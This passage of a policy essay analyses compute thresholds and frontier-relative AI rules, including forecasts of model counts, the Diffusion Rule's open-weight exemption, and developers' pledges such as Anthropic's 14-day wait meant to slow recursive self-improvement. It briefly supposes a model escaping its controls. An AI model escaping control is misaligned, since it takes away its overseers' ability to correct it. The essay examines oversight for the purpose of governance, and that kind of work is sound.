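| 2.5-fold | $8 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP | About ten weeks |
| Threefold | $4 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP | Five to six weeks |
| Sixfold | $4 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP | Less than four days |

In March 2023 only a few companies could have exceeded the ceiling. With a threefold gain, anyone with the data, the skill and the money to rent a thousand old chips for six weeks could exceed it by September 2026.

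These rates are very uncertain. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, cites research finding that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling training compute every nine months. That is about 2.5-fold a year, so threefold is a little faster than the research suggests and sixfold is deliberately fast. DeepSeek-R1 gives a rough check. It came out 22 months after GPT-4 and, by MIRI's estimate, took about a fifth of the compute, which also implies a gain of about 2.5-fold a year. The true gain was larger, because DeepSeek-R1 is more capable than GPT-4.

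The estimated gain in efficiency depends heavily on whether it includes post-training and on how ability is measured. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that post-training can improve a model as much as a 5-fold to 20-fold increase in training compute would. The threefold and sixfold results differ by a factor of about 11, so counting or ignoring post-training could account for the whole difference. Efficiency would also probably appear to rise much more slowly when measured by log-perplexity, on which GPT-5.2 barely differs from GPT-4, than when measured by the ECI.

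A ceiling on using models, as well as on training them, would be even harder to enforce. OpenAI released the parameters of gpt-oss-120B in August 2025 for anyone to download. At four bits per parameter, a common compressed format, 120 billion parameters take up about 60 gigabytes. That is more than an ordinary gaming graphics card can hold in memory, but an expensive laptop can hold it. People can therefore run a model more capable than GPT-4 at home, though they couldn't train one there.

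By contrast, a ceiling stated in compute allows more capable models as training methods improve. Suppose the letter had set the limit at $2 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP instead of at GPT-4's ability. After three and a half years of threefold annual gains, a training run at the limit would produce a model that would have taken about $9 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP in March 2023, or about 47 times the limit.

As methods improve, a given amount of compute can produce a more capable model, which is a reason to lower a compute threshold over time. Heim and Koessler point out that the same progress is also a reason to raise it, because start-ups and academics can then obtain capable models, and a lower threshold would burden many of them. Cheaper chips also let more developers afford a given amount of compute, though they don't change what it can achieve. A regulator who raises the threshold to spare those developers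 accepts more risk.

Whoever sets the limit could keep the permitted ability constant by stating it in "effective compute" for a given year, much as economists state prices in the dollars of a given year. A limit of $10^{25}$ FLOP at 2023 efficiency would be about $4 \times 10^{23}$ actual FLOP in 2026, assuming efficiency triples each year. But as *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* notes, there is no agreed way to calculate effective compute. Calculating it would first require choosing a measure of performance, which is the problem the compute limit was supposed to avoid.

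### How many models each baseline covers

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many released models will exceed various compute thresholds by 2028. They also forecast how many will be within a certain range of the compute used in the largest training run so far, which is a moving baseline. For example, they suggest that a regulator could identify the largest model at the start of each three-month period, and a rule could cover every model trained in that period with at least a tenth of that model's compute.

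They began with the total compute available for AI work and assumed that it grows about 4.1-fold a year. This rate is a weighted average of 3.4-fold, from a detailed forecast, and 6.3-fold, the growth in training compute from 2017 to 2023 in Epoch AI's database of notable models. The forecast has three times as much weight. They assigned 40% of the compute to training models for release in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028.

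Next, Kumar and Manning divided the training compute among models of different sizes. In 2023, about 90% of it went to models within a factor of ten of the largest, and about 9% to models 10 to 100 times smaller than the largest. They assumed that roughly this pattern continues, and that the largest run takes between 5% and 50% of the year's training compute. They ran the simulation 1,000 times, each time drawing the uncertain quantities at random, filling each size range with models until its compute ran out, and counting the models above each threshold.

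The table gives their median forecasts, with 90% intervals in brackets.

| Models counted | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above $10^{25}$ FLOP, total by year's end | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 117 (76–201) | 165 (103–306) |
| Above $10^{26}$ FLOP, total by year's end | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 47 (27–81) | 81 (45–148) |
| Within a factor of ten of the largest run, new that year | 14 (7–25) | 15 (6–29) | 16 (7–31) | 15 (7–35) |

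The table exaggerates the contrast because its last row counts only new models, while the other rows count every model released so far. The median count for $10^{25}$ FLOP at the end of 2024 was 23. Subtracting each year's median from the next gives about 22 new models above that threshold in 2025, 32 in 2026, 40 in 2027 and 48 in 2028. The contrast is still large, because a regulator with a fixed threshold has more new models to deal with every year, while one with a moving threshold has about 15 a year.

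A short calculation, which Kumar and Manning do not give, shows where the constant 15 comes from. Let $T$ be a year's total training compute, $M$ the largest run and $s = M/T$ the largest run's share. Simplify their pattern slightly, so that models of size $m$ or less receive a share $m/M$ of the compute. Models with sizes between $x$ and $x + dx$ then receive $T\,dx/M$ in total, and each uses $x$, so there are $T\,dx/(Mx)$ of them. Adding up all the models within a factor $r$ of the largest gives

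$$N = \frac{T}{M}\int_{M/r}^{M}\frac{dx}{x} = \frac{\ln r}{s}$$

The total compute cancels out. On a logarithmic scale, the midpoint of Kumar and Manning's range for $s$ is about 0.158. With $r = 10$, this gives 14.6 models, almost exactly their forecast.

The steady number therefore depends on the assumption that the largest run's share of compute doesn't drift. If many companies were training at nearly the same scale and the share fell to 5%, a rule covering models within a factor of ten would catch about 46 models a year. If the share rose to 50%, the rule would catch about five. For 2024, when the largest run in the database took an unusually small share, Kumar and Manning's own median is 31.

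The same formula explains the growth in the number of new models above a fixed threshold. In this case, $r$ is the ratio of the largest run to the threshold, and it grows about 4.1-fold a year. The number of new models above the threshold therefore rises each year by $\ln 4.1 / 0.158$, or about nine. This increase continues even if the leading companies' lead over the others stays the same.

Kumar and Manning checked their method against 2020 to 2023, and every actual count fell inside their 90% intervals. They had used the same years to set the method's assumptions, so this is weaker support than a test on other years would be. Some of the intervals were very wide. For models within a factor of ten of the largest run in 2021, the interval was 5 to 34, with a median of 9, and the actual number was 19. The actual numbers for the four years were 7, 19, 16 and 11, so a regulator shouldn't plan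 for exactly 15 every year.

The totals also differ from the number of models that a particular law would cover. The EU would not regulate a model available only in China, and its rules may not apply to video generators. The forecast leaves out companies that modify other developers' models, but the rules might cover them. The database includes only models that meet some test of importance, such as a training cost above a million dollars, so the medians are probably too low, though less so for the largest models.

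Above all, the forecasts count models without measuring how dangerous they are. Kumar and Manning themselves say that the choice of threshold depends partly on whether risk comes from absolute compute or from compute relative to the frontier. Suppose the largest model, trained with $3 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, has a dangerous ability. If the largest run grows 4.1-fold a year, this model drops out of the moving category after about 20 months, with its ability unchanged. The model that scored 160 dropped out in the same way under a one-year lag.

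By then, with efficiency tripling each year, other developers can match the original model using about $5 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP. The moving threshold covers neither the original nor these newer models. A fixed threshold of $3 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP still covers the original but misses the newer ones. Only a limit on the dangerous ability itself would cover them all.

### What happens when the rule is a ban

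Most frontier-relative definitions so far attach duties, such as testing, to the models they cover. A ban works differently because it affects which models developers build, and therefore which models the definition uses for comparison. The conclusions in this part are deduced from the form of such a rule, and no study has tested them.

Let $B_n$ be the score of the best model after $n$ cycles of development, on some agreed measure. If nobody may exceed the current best, the next model must satisfy $m(x_{n+1}) \leq B_n$. The new best score is whichever is higher, the old best or the new model's, so

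$$B_{n+1} = \max(B_n,\, m(x_{n+1})) = B_n$$

If everyone obeys a ban on exceeding "the most powerful current model", the baseline never moves, even though the rule allows it to, because no one builds a more powerful model. In March 2023, when GPT-4 was the best model, such a ban would have had the same effect as a ban on exceeding GPT-4.

The freeze applies only to the chosen measure. If the measure is training compute, capability keeps rising as methods improve. Capability can also rise under a freeze on test scores, because scores vary between tests. Suppose the ceiling is the highest score anyone has recorded, and repeated tests of the same model vary with a standard deviation of one point. After ten tests of the leading model, its highest score will be about 1.5 points above its true level on average. A rival could then build a slightly better model that still scores below the ceiling.

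A drafter might prefer to allow small improvements. If each new model may exceed the best one by a proportion $g$, and developers use the whole allowance every time, then

$$B_n = (1+g)^n B_0$$

If each new model may be up to 5% more powerful than the current best, the best model after ten cycles can be $1.05^{10} \approx 1.63$ times as powerful as the first, even though no single model broke the rule or made a large jump.

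The length of a cycle matters as much as the margin, because ten monthly cycles allow the same growth in less than a year that ten yearly cycles allow in a decade. If the measure is training compute, 29 steps of 5% produce a 4.1-fold increase, so a company that released a model every twelve or thirteen days could keep up with the annual growth Kumar and Manning assume. It might not need 29 training runs, because it could save copies of one model during training and release each as a new model. An allowance therefore has to limit progress over a period, such as 5% a year, regardless of how many models are released.

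A percentage allowance makes little sense on the ECI, because Epoch AI chose the scale for convenience and zero has no special meaning. The allowance would have to be in points, so successive allowances would add up instead of compounding. Even so, nine steps of two points would cover the 17 points between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra.

Now suppose that one developer is outside the rule. It might be a company in a country that has not joined, or a military laboratory. Let $I_n$ be the best score among developers bound by the rule, and $O_n$ the outsider's best. If the comparator is the best model in the world, each bound developer may build up to

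$$\max(I_n, O_n)$$

Once the outsider takes the lead, its progress sets the limit for everyone else. They can advance as fast as it does, one step behind. The table shows this over ten cycles, with a starting score of 100 and an outsider that improves by 10% each cycle.

| Ban | Developers outside the rule | Ceiling after ten cycles | Best model after ten cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing above a fixed 100 | None | 100 | 100 |
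| Nothing above the current best | None | 100 | 100 |
| Nothing more than 5% above the current best | None | 163 | 163 |
| Nothing above a fixed 100 | One | 100 | 259 |
| Nothing above the current best | One | 259 | 259 |

Whether the last row is a failure depends on what the ban is for. Compliant developers need not fear falling far behind, which might persuade more of them to accept the ban. Some companies' own safety pledges depend on rivals' progress for a similar reason. But the ban no longer limits how powerful AI becomes, and the first developer to reach each new level is always one that refused to be bound by it. A drafter could count only models from bound developers as comparators. The ceiling would then hold, but those developers would fall further behind the outsider every cycle.

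### The Diffusion Rule's open-weight exemption

American export controls briefly included a limit that outsiders could raise. It was part of the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security published in the last days of the Biden administration. The rule was meant to stop the most advanced models and chips from reaching America's adversaries.

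The rule required a licence to export the parameters of models trained with $10^{26}$ operations or more, with exceptions for certain recipients in allied countries. It did not control open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameters. It also exempted some unpublished models, based on how they compared with the best open-weight model.

To use this exemption, an exporter first had to identify the most advanced published model according to "an aggregate of widely used benchmarks". The exporter then had to estimate how many operations training an equally capable model would take with the most efficient published methods. If the exporter's own model had been trained with fewer operations than that, it needed no licence.

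Call the estimated number $c(t)$. The rule said that this number "should not decrease with algorithmic improvements", so the most natural reading is that the limit was

$$L(t) = \max\left(10^{26},\ \max_{u \leq t} c(u)\right)$$

which can rise but never fall. In January 2025 the exemption made no difference, because the bureau knew of no open-weight model trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations. But suppose someone had later published a model that would take $3 \times 10^{26}$ operations to match. American companies could then have exported any model trained with less than that. If researchers had gone on to find a method that needed only half as many operations, the limit would have stayed at $3 \times 10^{26}$. Without that protection, a company could have exported a model legally one month and needed a licence for it the next, without having changed it.

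*The Parting Blow*, the law firm ArentFox Schiff's summary of the rule, says that the exemption let the scale "float upwards" with published models. Any developer, including a Chinese company that the rule was meant to hold back, could have raised the scale by publishing a strong enough model.

The exemption's final comparison was between the amounts of compute used to train models, not their capabilities. The Bureau of Industry and Security noted that companies with secret methods got more capability from the same compute. Such a company could have used $2.5 \times 10^{26}$ operations to train a model better than any published one and still have qualified for the exemption in the example above. Another company might have used $4 \times 10^{26}$ operations to train a worse model and needed a licence. A very efficient open-weight model like DeepSeek-R1 would not have raised the limit, however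 good it was, because matching it took so few operations.

The case for the exemption holds even if the open-weight model is unsafe, because it depends on what a restriction can still achieve. The bureau argued that controls on models below $10^{26}$ operations would be ineffective because copies were already stored around the world and foreign sources offered similar models. The same reasoning applies to an unpublished model that adds nothing to what an adversary can download. This is a sensible reason to compare models, but a comparison on general benchmarks can miss a model that is worse overall yet better at a specific task, such as designing toxic chemicals.

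The rule also tried to stop companies from staying below the limit through distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on the output of a stronger one. If more than 10% of a model's training operations used unpublished data generated by a single model, the exporter had to count the operations spent generating that data. If the generating model's parameters were also unpublished, the exporter had to count the operations used to train that model as well.

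Exporters could classify their own models using guidance from the bureau, or technical opinions from the US AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy, if any had been published. Otherwise, they could ask the bureau to decide, which ArentFox Schiff recommended for anyone who dreaded doing the comparison themselves.

For chips, the Bureau of Industry and Security used a moving baseline but set it in advance. It limited how much computing power approved data-centre companies from countries outside the group of close allies could install in each country. The bureau set the limits about 12 months behind the size of cluster that it expected the most advanced models to need, and published them as a schedule that rose eightfold from the first quarter of 2025 to 2027. Companies could plan around the schedule without knowing how much computing power the most advanced models needed. But if the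 bureau's forecast had been wrong, the real lag could have been much more or much less than a year.

On 13 May 2025, two days before exporters had to start complying with most of the rule, the Department of Commerce under President Trump announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it, so nobody found out how well any of this would work.

### Whether definitions should follow the frontier

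Maldonado's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, a short piece published by the think tank Center for Data Innovation, argues for moving definitions on the grounds that lawmakers meant to regulate a few exceptional models and fixed compute thresholds will soon cover far more. Grok 3 became the first model above $10^{26}$ FLOP in February 2025, and Maldonado cites Epoch AI's projection of roughly 30 notable models above that threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. California, New York and Illinois now all use this threshold.

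She also objects that training compute is a poor basis for deciding which rules apply to a model. Developers can distil a large model into a smaller one, or prune it by removing parameters, and keep much of its ability with a fraction of the training compute. Different rules can therefore apply to two equally capable models. She wants Congress to direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, to develop a "dynamic definition" with the industry and update it regularly.

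The forecasts support her first point. Kumar and Manning's median forecast of 81 models above $10^{26}$ FLOP by the end of 2028 is consistent with rapid growth, and they warn that such numbers could strain regulators and burden many developers. But a rule that covers many models isn't necessarily mistaken. If 200 models could each help someone cause mass casualties, a law against that danger should cover all 200. The projection shows that oversight will cost more, but not whether the extra models need it.

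Maldonado's complaint that the threshold covers too many models is a reason to raise it, but her complaint that small models can have the abilities of large ones is a reason to lower it or to stop using compute. She proposes a definition based on "capabilities relevant to the risks", which resembles the danger-based definition of Anderljung and colleagues and need not follow the frontier. She hopes to identify both "today's technological frontier and tomorrow's greatest risks", but the frontier models and the riskiest models become different groups as models age.

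A better argument for a baseline that moves with the frontier is that the danger a model poses may depend partly on what everyone else has. Heim and Koessler list several developments that could justify a higher threshold, including defensive uses of AI and a society better at coping with attacks. This is plausible in computer security. Once defenders have used a stronger model to find and repair the weaknesses an older one can exploit, the older model is less of a threat. The argument is much less plausible for biological weapons, because a better model doesn't protect anyone from a pathogen until somebody has developed, made and distributed a vaccine or treatment.

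Heim and Koessler also expect thresholds to rise as people learn which models are harmless. That is a good reason to raise a threshold, but it depends on testing. An automatic rule raises the threshold whenever someone trains a larger model, even if no one has learned anything more about the older ones. Heim and Koessler therefore want regulators to be able to adjust even a threshold that moves automatically.

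The choice between a fixed and a moving baseline should depend on what the rule requires developers to do. A moving baseline is reasonable for a duty to test new models and report the results, since it directs limited staff to the models that people understand least. If the rule requires safeguards against a particular danger, the baseline should be a fixed level of the dangerous ability. A ban also needs a fixed baseline, because a moving one works the same as a fixed one if everyone complies and loosens the ban if one developer doesn't.

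A regulator could use the frontier to decide when a model comes under the rules and evidence to decide when it leaves. A new model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run would be covered until tests showed that it lacked the dangerous abilities. By Kumar and Manning's median estimates, about 60 models would come under the rules between 2025 and 2028, compared with about 142 under a fixed threshold of $10^{25}$ FLOP. The regulator would still need another way to find small models that later reach the same abilities with far less compute.

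## Developers' own restrictions on models that advance the frontier

A regulator has to get most of the evidence about whether a model advances the frontier from the company that built it. Several companies have written restrictions for their own models that depend on how those models compare with others, but the companies interpret these restrictions themselves and can rewrite them.

### Anthropic's early statements and Claude 3

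Anthropic finished training the first version of its model Claude in the summer of 2022. According to TIME's *Inside Anthropic, the AI Company*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, decided not to release it because he wanted to avoid starting a race to build bigger and perhaps more dangerous systems. OpenAI released ChatGPT about three months later, and such a race began.

In its March 2023 essay *Core Views on AI Safety*, Anthropic wrote that it generally did not publish its work on capabilities because it did not want to speed up progress in them. It had begun to release Claude now that "the gap between it and the public state of the art" was smaller. The essay compares Claude with the best public model, and suggests that Anthropic would hesitate to release a model far ahead of the best public one. But it explained a past decision and made no promise about later models. Anthropic also did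 not intend to stay behind in what it built. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity* reported that the company thought leading on safety required building advanced models.

In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3, which TIME called "by some measures" the most capable AI system then available to the public. Critics accused the company of breaking a promise not to advance the frontier. The promise was known from accounts of private conversations, not from a published policy. Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor, was among those who recalled an assurance that Anthropic would not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch. These recollections are evidence that Anthropic's leaders gave people this impression, but they don't establish the exact words or how long the assurance was supposed to last.

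Even an exact record might not have settled the dispute, because "meaningfully" does not specify how large an advance must be. On the MMLU exam, Anthropic reported 86.8% for the largest Claude 3 model, against the 86.4% that OpenAI had reported for GPT-4. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, Anthropic reported 50.4% for its model against 35.7% for GPT-4. Claude 3 therefore hardly advanced the frontier on MMLU but advanced it a good deal on GPQA.

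A written promise is easier to check than an unwritten one, but the company can still change it. In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which uses a series of AI Safety Levels to require stronger safeguards for models with more dangerous abilities. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that the policy committed Anthropic to define level 4 by the time it reached level 3. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model with level 3 protections, without publishing the detailed warning tests for level 4 that it had promised. Anthropic replied that an October 2024 revision had replaced the 2023 policy, and that the current version specified which capabilities would require level 4.

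### Comparison with the developer's last tested model

The 2023 policy also contained a comparative trigger. Anthropic had to test a model for dangerous abilities each time its "effective compute" rose fourfold, including during training, and every three months regardless. The 2024 revision kept the fourfold threshold, measured from the last model to undergo a full assessment, and lengthened the interval to six months.

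A model's effective compute is the amount of training compute that a developer would have needed to reach the same performance with an older, reference method. If a model uses $C$ operations and its method is $g$ times as efficient as the reference method, its effective compute is

$$E = g \cdot C$$

Suppose a company has fully tested model A and then trains models B and C.

| Model | Training compute | Efficiency compared with A's method | Effective compute | Rise since the last tested model | Full test needed? |
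|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 \times 10^{25}$ | 1 | $1 \times 10^{25}$ | – | Already tested |
| B | $2 \times 10^{25}$ | 1.5 | $3 \times 10^{25}$ | 3-fold | No |
| C | $2 \times 10^{25}$ | 2.5 | $5 \times 10^{25}$ | 5-fold | Yes |

Model C needs a test although it used no more compute than B, because the company's methods improved in between. The comparator should be the last *tested* model, because a company that compared each model with its immediate predecessor could avoid testing indefinitely while small advances compounded. C's effective compute, for example, is only 1.7 times B's.

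A developer can estimate $g$ for its own models by fitting a curve to the results of smaller ones, as OpenAI did for GPT-4. But a curve fitted to pretraining results misses much of what post-training adds, so Anthropic also set a time limit that applies even if effective compute has hardly changed.

Other developers chose different multiples. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, called for tests whenever effective compute more than doubled. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, set a goal of testing at every sixfold increase. If effective compute grew a hundredfold, these rules would require six tests at OpenAI, three at Anthropic and two at Google DeepMind, not counting the tests added by time limits.

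These multiples determine when a model is tested and don't measure how dangerous it is. Between two tests, a model can reach almost four times the effective compute of the one that passed. The company therefore has to set its warning level far enough below the dangerous level that a model can't get from one to the other between tests. If it doesn't know where the dangerous level is, it can't know whether fourfold is too large an increase.

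Under a trigger of this kind, a company that is years behind the leader has to test its models as often as the leader does, and rivals' releases don't change the schedule. This makes sense for a testing requirement, because testing is cheap compared with training. Companies have been much less willing to disregard their rivals when a restriction could make them lose their place in the market.

### Conditions about rivals

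OpenAI's 2018 charter contains one of the earliest pledges that depend on a rival's progress. OpenAI promised that if it fell behind a safety-conscious project with good values that was close to building artificial general intelligence, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it.

In earlier versions of its policy, Anthropic promised to pause if its safeguards were inadequate for the models it was developing. Under the February 2026 version, the news site Semafor reported, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

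Only one company at a time can have a significant lead over all the others, so if every developer adopted Anthropic's condition, at most one would have to pause, and none would if the top two were close. The pause would also shrink the lead that justified it. Suppose a company is five months ahead and considers a two-month lead significant. If its rivals keep going, its obligation to pause ends after three months, whether or not its safeguards are ready.

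The argument for such a condition is that a pause by a company without a lead barely reduces the danger, because others will soon build the same thing, perhaps with less care. This is reasonable when the danger comes from the technology existing anywhere, but weaker when it comes from the company's own model. If that model might escape its controls, for example, the existence of an equally capable rival model doesn't make an escape less harmful.

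Whether the condition ever applies depends on what "significant" means. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical commentary, quotes Amodei as writing in October 2026 that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably lost much of "a several-month model lead". So Anthropic believed it had been several months ahead, though it could have been wrong, since a rival may have had a better unreleased model.

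A clause OpenAI added to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025 lets it adjust its own requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to confirm first that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Anthropic had reserved a similar right in a footnote to its 2024 policy, reasoning that its own model would then add little risk.

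OpenAI's promise to remain more protective than the least careful developer still allows it to come close to that developer's standard. A reckless release can therefore loosen the rules for careful companies, just as a developer not bound by a ban raises the limit when the ban has a moving baseline. OpenAI's most useful condition is the public announcement, because outsiders can see whether it has happened and dispute the comparison.

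OpenAI also compared its models with rivals' existing releases when deciding whether to publish gpt-oss, its 2025 open-weight models. Its researchers concluded that even a version modified for misuse was less capable in the riskiest fields than OpenAI's o3, which the company had judged to be below its "high" level of danger. They also concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capabilities available from existing open-weight models but did not substantially advance the frontier. These findings contributed to the decision to release the models.

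Comparing gpt-oss with o3 supports a claim about how dangerous gpt-oss is, while comparing it with other open models, a test like the one in the Diffusion Rule's exemption, supports only a claim about how much difference its release makes. Each release makes it easier to claim that the next one adds little, because the newly published model becomes one of the open models used for comparison.

### Anthropic's 14-day wait

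*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) announced that Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier of capabilities" before using it in research to make future models more capable. This is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help to build better models, which then help to build still better ones.

The restriction concerns only what Anthropic does with the model internally. According to Parekh's *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (2026), safety and security staff can use the model during the wait, and Amodei calls his voluntary steps experiments, not permanent commitments. Anthropic also delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei, quoted in CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026), said Anthropic had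 separately paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve the software that detects misuse.

Amodei wants a law to impose a longer wait, initially perhaps 60 to 90 days, that a government agency could extend substantially. The law would restrict a frontier model "with significantly greater capabilities", and according to Parekh it would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. It would therefore need one comparison to decide which companies it covers and another to decide which of their models have to wait.

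In September 2026, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a pause made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not have learned much about the dangers of stronger models from the weak ones of that time. He changed his mind partly because AI had begun to speed up its own development. This gives the wait a more specific purpose than the 2023 letter had, and that purpose is the best guide to what its trigger should mean.

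### Which models have to wait

Neither version specifies a measure. The voluntary version sets no margin, and the legal version's only margin is the word "significantly". It is also unclear whether "the frontier" means the best model anywhere, the best released model or the best model Anthropic has.

A model that leads in biology and trails in everything else advances the frontier of capabilities in the literal sense, though it might not lead on a combined index. Applying the wait to it would achieve little, because a model that is mediocre at programming and at designing experiments would not do much to improve its successor. A model that leads only in AI research might score below the leader on a broad index and so be exempt from the wait, even though the wait is meant for such models. The measure that fits the wait's purpose is how much faster researchers can improve models when they use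 the new one.

A model that matches the best one at a fifth of the running cost doesn't advance the frontier of capabilities, but it lets a developer run five times as many copies on the same budget. The extra copies could speed up research considerably, unless researchers are short of chips for experiments rather than help running them. A drafter could cover this case by comparing what models achieve on a fixed budget, so that the cheaper model counts as more capable.

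The choice of comparator matters most when a company's new model beats its own previous best but trails a rival's. Suppose Anthropic's best model scores 158 on some index, its new one scores 163 and a competitor's scores 167. If the frontier means the best model anywhere, Anthropic can use the new model without waiting, even though its researchers would have a better assistant and their work would speed up. The wait would then apply only to the leader, and followers could use each new model immediately until they caught up. Comparing the new model with the company's own previous best fits the purpose better and requires no information about other companies' models.

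| New model | Ahead of the best model anywhere? | Ahead of the company's own best? | Would it speed up the company's AI research? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leads only in biology | In one field | In one field | Probably little |
| Leads only in AI research | In one field | In one field | Yes |
| Equals the best at a fifth of the cost | No | No | Probably |
| Better than the company's last model, worse than a rival's | No | Yes | Yes |

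Anthropic's pledge covers the 14 days "after training". Developers save copies of a model during training, and a partly trained copy may already be better than anything the company has used before. Read literally, the pledge would not stop researchers from using such a copy while training continued. Anthropic may not intend this, and a law could prevent it by starting the wait when the company first saves a copy that beats the comparator.

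A company that improves its models a little every few days could read "each model" in two ways. If every improved copy counts, researchers always work with a model at least two weeks old. If only major new models count, researchers can use all the intermediate improvements immediately and have to wait only occasionally.

### How much time the wait gains

A wait of 14 days does not delay the next model by 14 days, because researchers continue to work with the old one. Suppose the new model would make research $s$ times as fast. In a wait of $w$ days, the company does work that would have taken $w/s$ days with the new model, so it loses

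$$d = w\left(1 - \frac{1}{s}\right)$$

provided that the next model needs at least that much work. If the new model makes research 25% faster, a 14-day wait costs 2.8 days. If it doubles the speed, the wait costs seven.

METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff in the autumn of 2026, and its estimate gives a rough idea of $s$. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, as WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports. Tech Trenches gives METR's range as 1.3 to 3 times, with around 80% of the increase probably due to Anthropic's own use of AI. Several models contributed to that increase over the year, but even if a single new model had produced the whole doubling, the 14-day wait would have delayed Anthropic by a week.

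The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström thinks the offer is hopelessly small. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he supposes that six more generations of Claude separate the start of full self-improvement from the point where Anthropic can no longer stop it. Waiting 14 days each time would then gain $6 \times 14 = 84$ days. He assumes that no progress happens during the waits, which corresponds to a very large $s$ in the formula. With $s = 2$ the gain would be 42 days, so his estimate is generous to Anthropic. He also suspects that the real number of generations is far below six.

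Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, is less dismissive in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026). He used the group's model to estimate how long each measure would delay two milestones. The figures are medians, and he stresses that those for the legal wait are very uncertain.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
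|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout the period of rapid progress | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait from January 2027 | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

Lifland "generously" assumed that the legal wait would apply to every incremental improvement. Amodei's proposal covers only models with significantly greater capabilities, so its effect would probably be smaller. How much smaller depends on the required capability margin, which nobody has specified.

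These delays fall short of what Amodei hoped for. In September he wrote that an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time well. Applying Häggström's arithmetic to a wait of 60 to 90 days gives a delay of 12 to 18 months, but Lifland's more detailed estimate is under half a year. But besides proposing the wait, Amodei wants the government to block models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety.

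Lifland calls the 14-day version "non-negligible" and sees value in practising the technique. He would make the wait longer, and he prefers a cap on the compute that companies may use for AI research. Such a cap would not depend on deciding whether a model advances the frontier. According to CyberScoop, Amodei is open to limits on computing power but favours blocking models that lack safeguards, because this gives companies a reason to build safer models.

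Using his model, Lifland estimates that the six-week delay in pretraining pushes dangerous capabilities back by only two or three days, or slightly more, since research continues in the meantime. Amodei calls the same six weeks "substantial", because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Both can be right, since a company can lose much of its lead through a delay that hardly changes when the industry reaches a given capability.

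Häggström's main objection is that Anthropic should act whatever its competitors do. Amodei wants a longer wait but will not adopt one without assurance that OpenAI and others will do the same. Häggström replies that a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay or avoid doing so. Amodei rejects the premise. He believes that developers can build AI safely, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. He considers a halt infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and because the benefits are great.

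If Amodei is right that careful development can make the risks very small, a short wait that Anthropic can lengthen is a sensible start. Lifland doubts this and thinks it would take many years of slowdown to make the risk very small. Since America's lead over China is much shorter than that, he would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international agreement.

Amodei's defence of the 14-day delay itself is more modest. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports his view that even a limited delay stops a new model from starting work immediately on the next generation, and that Anthropic may extend it. A short trial would also show how hard it is to separate forbidden research from permitted research. For instance, safety staff might use the new model to build a better testing tool, which colleagues could then use to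 train a more capable model.

Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic draws this line itself. Amodei's essay suggests that an outside evaluator could judge which research is permitted, but, according to Tech Trenches, it doesn't say that anyone will check the 14 days or publish a log of what the new model did. The evaluators embedded at Anthropic could do so in principle, but Mowshowitz thinks that the AI companies have not given evaluators the full employee-like access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. Tech Trenches adds that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

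Mowshowitz worries more broadly about rules that rely on a company's account of itself, because a developer could satisfy the wording of a required risk report while ignoring its purpose. He notes that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with California's SB 53 and kept its own policy alongside it. He also doubts Anthropic's strategy of working at the frontier. Amodei argues that a leading company can pull others towards better safety practices, but concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz thinks this is a bad trade-off because he finds even Anthropic's safety practices inadequate. Concern about accelerating the field was also behind the decision to hold back Claude in 2022. The 14-day wait addresses only part of that concern, since it slows Anthropic's use of a new model but not rivals' efforts to match it.

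### A limit relative to people

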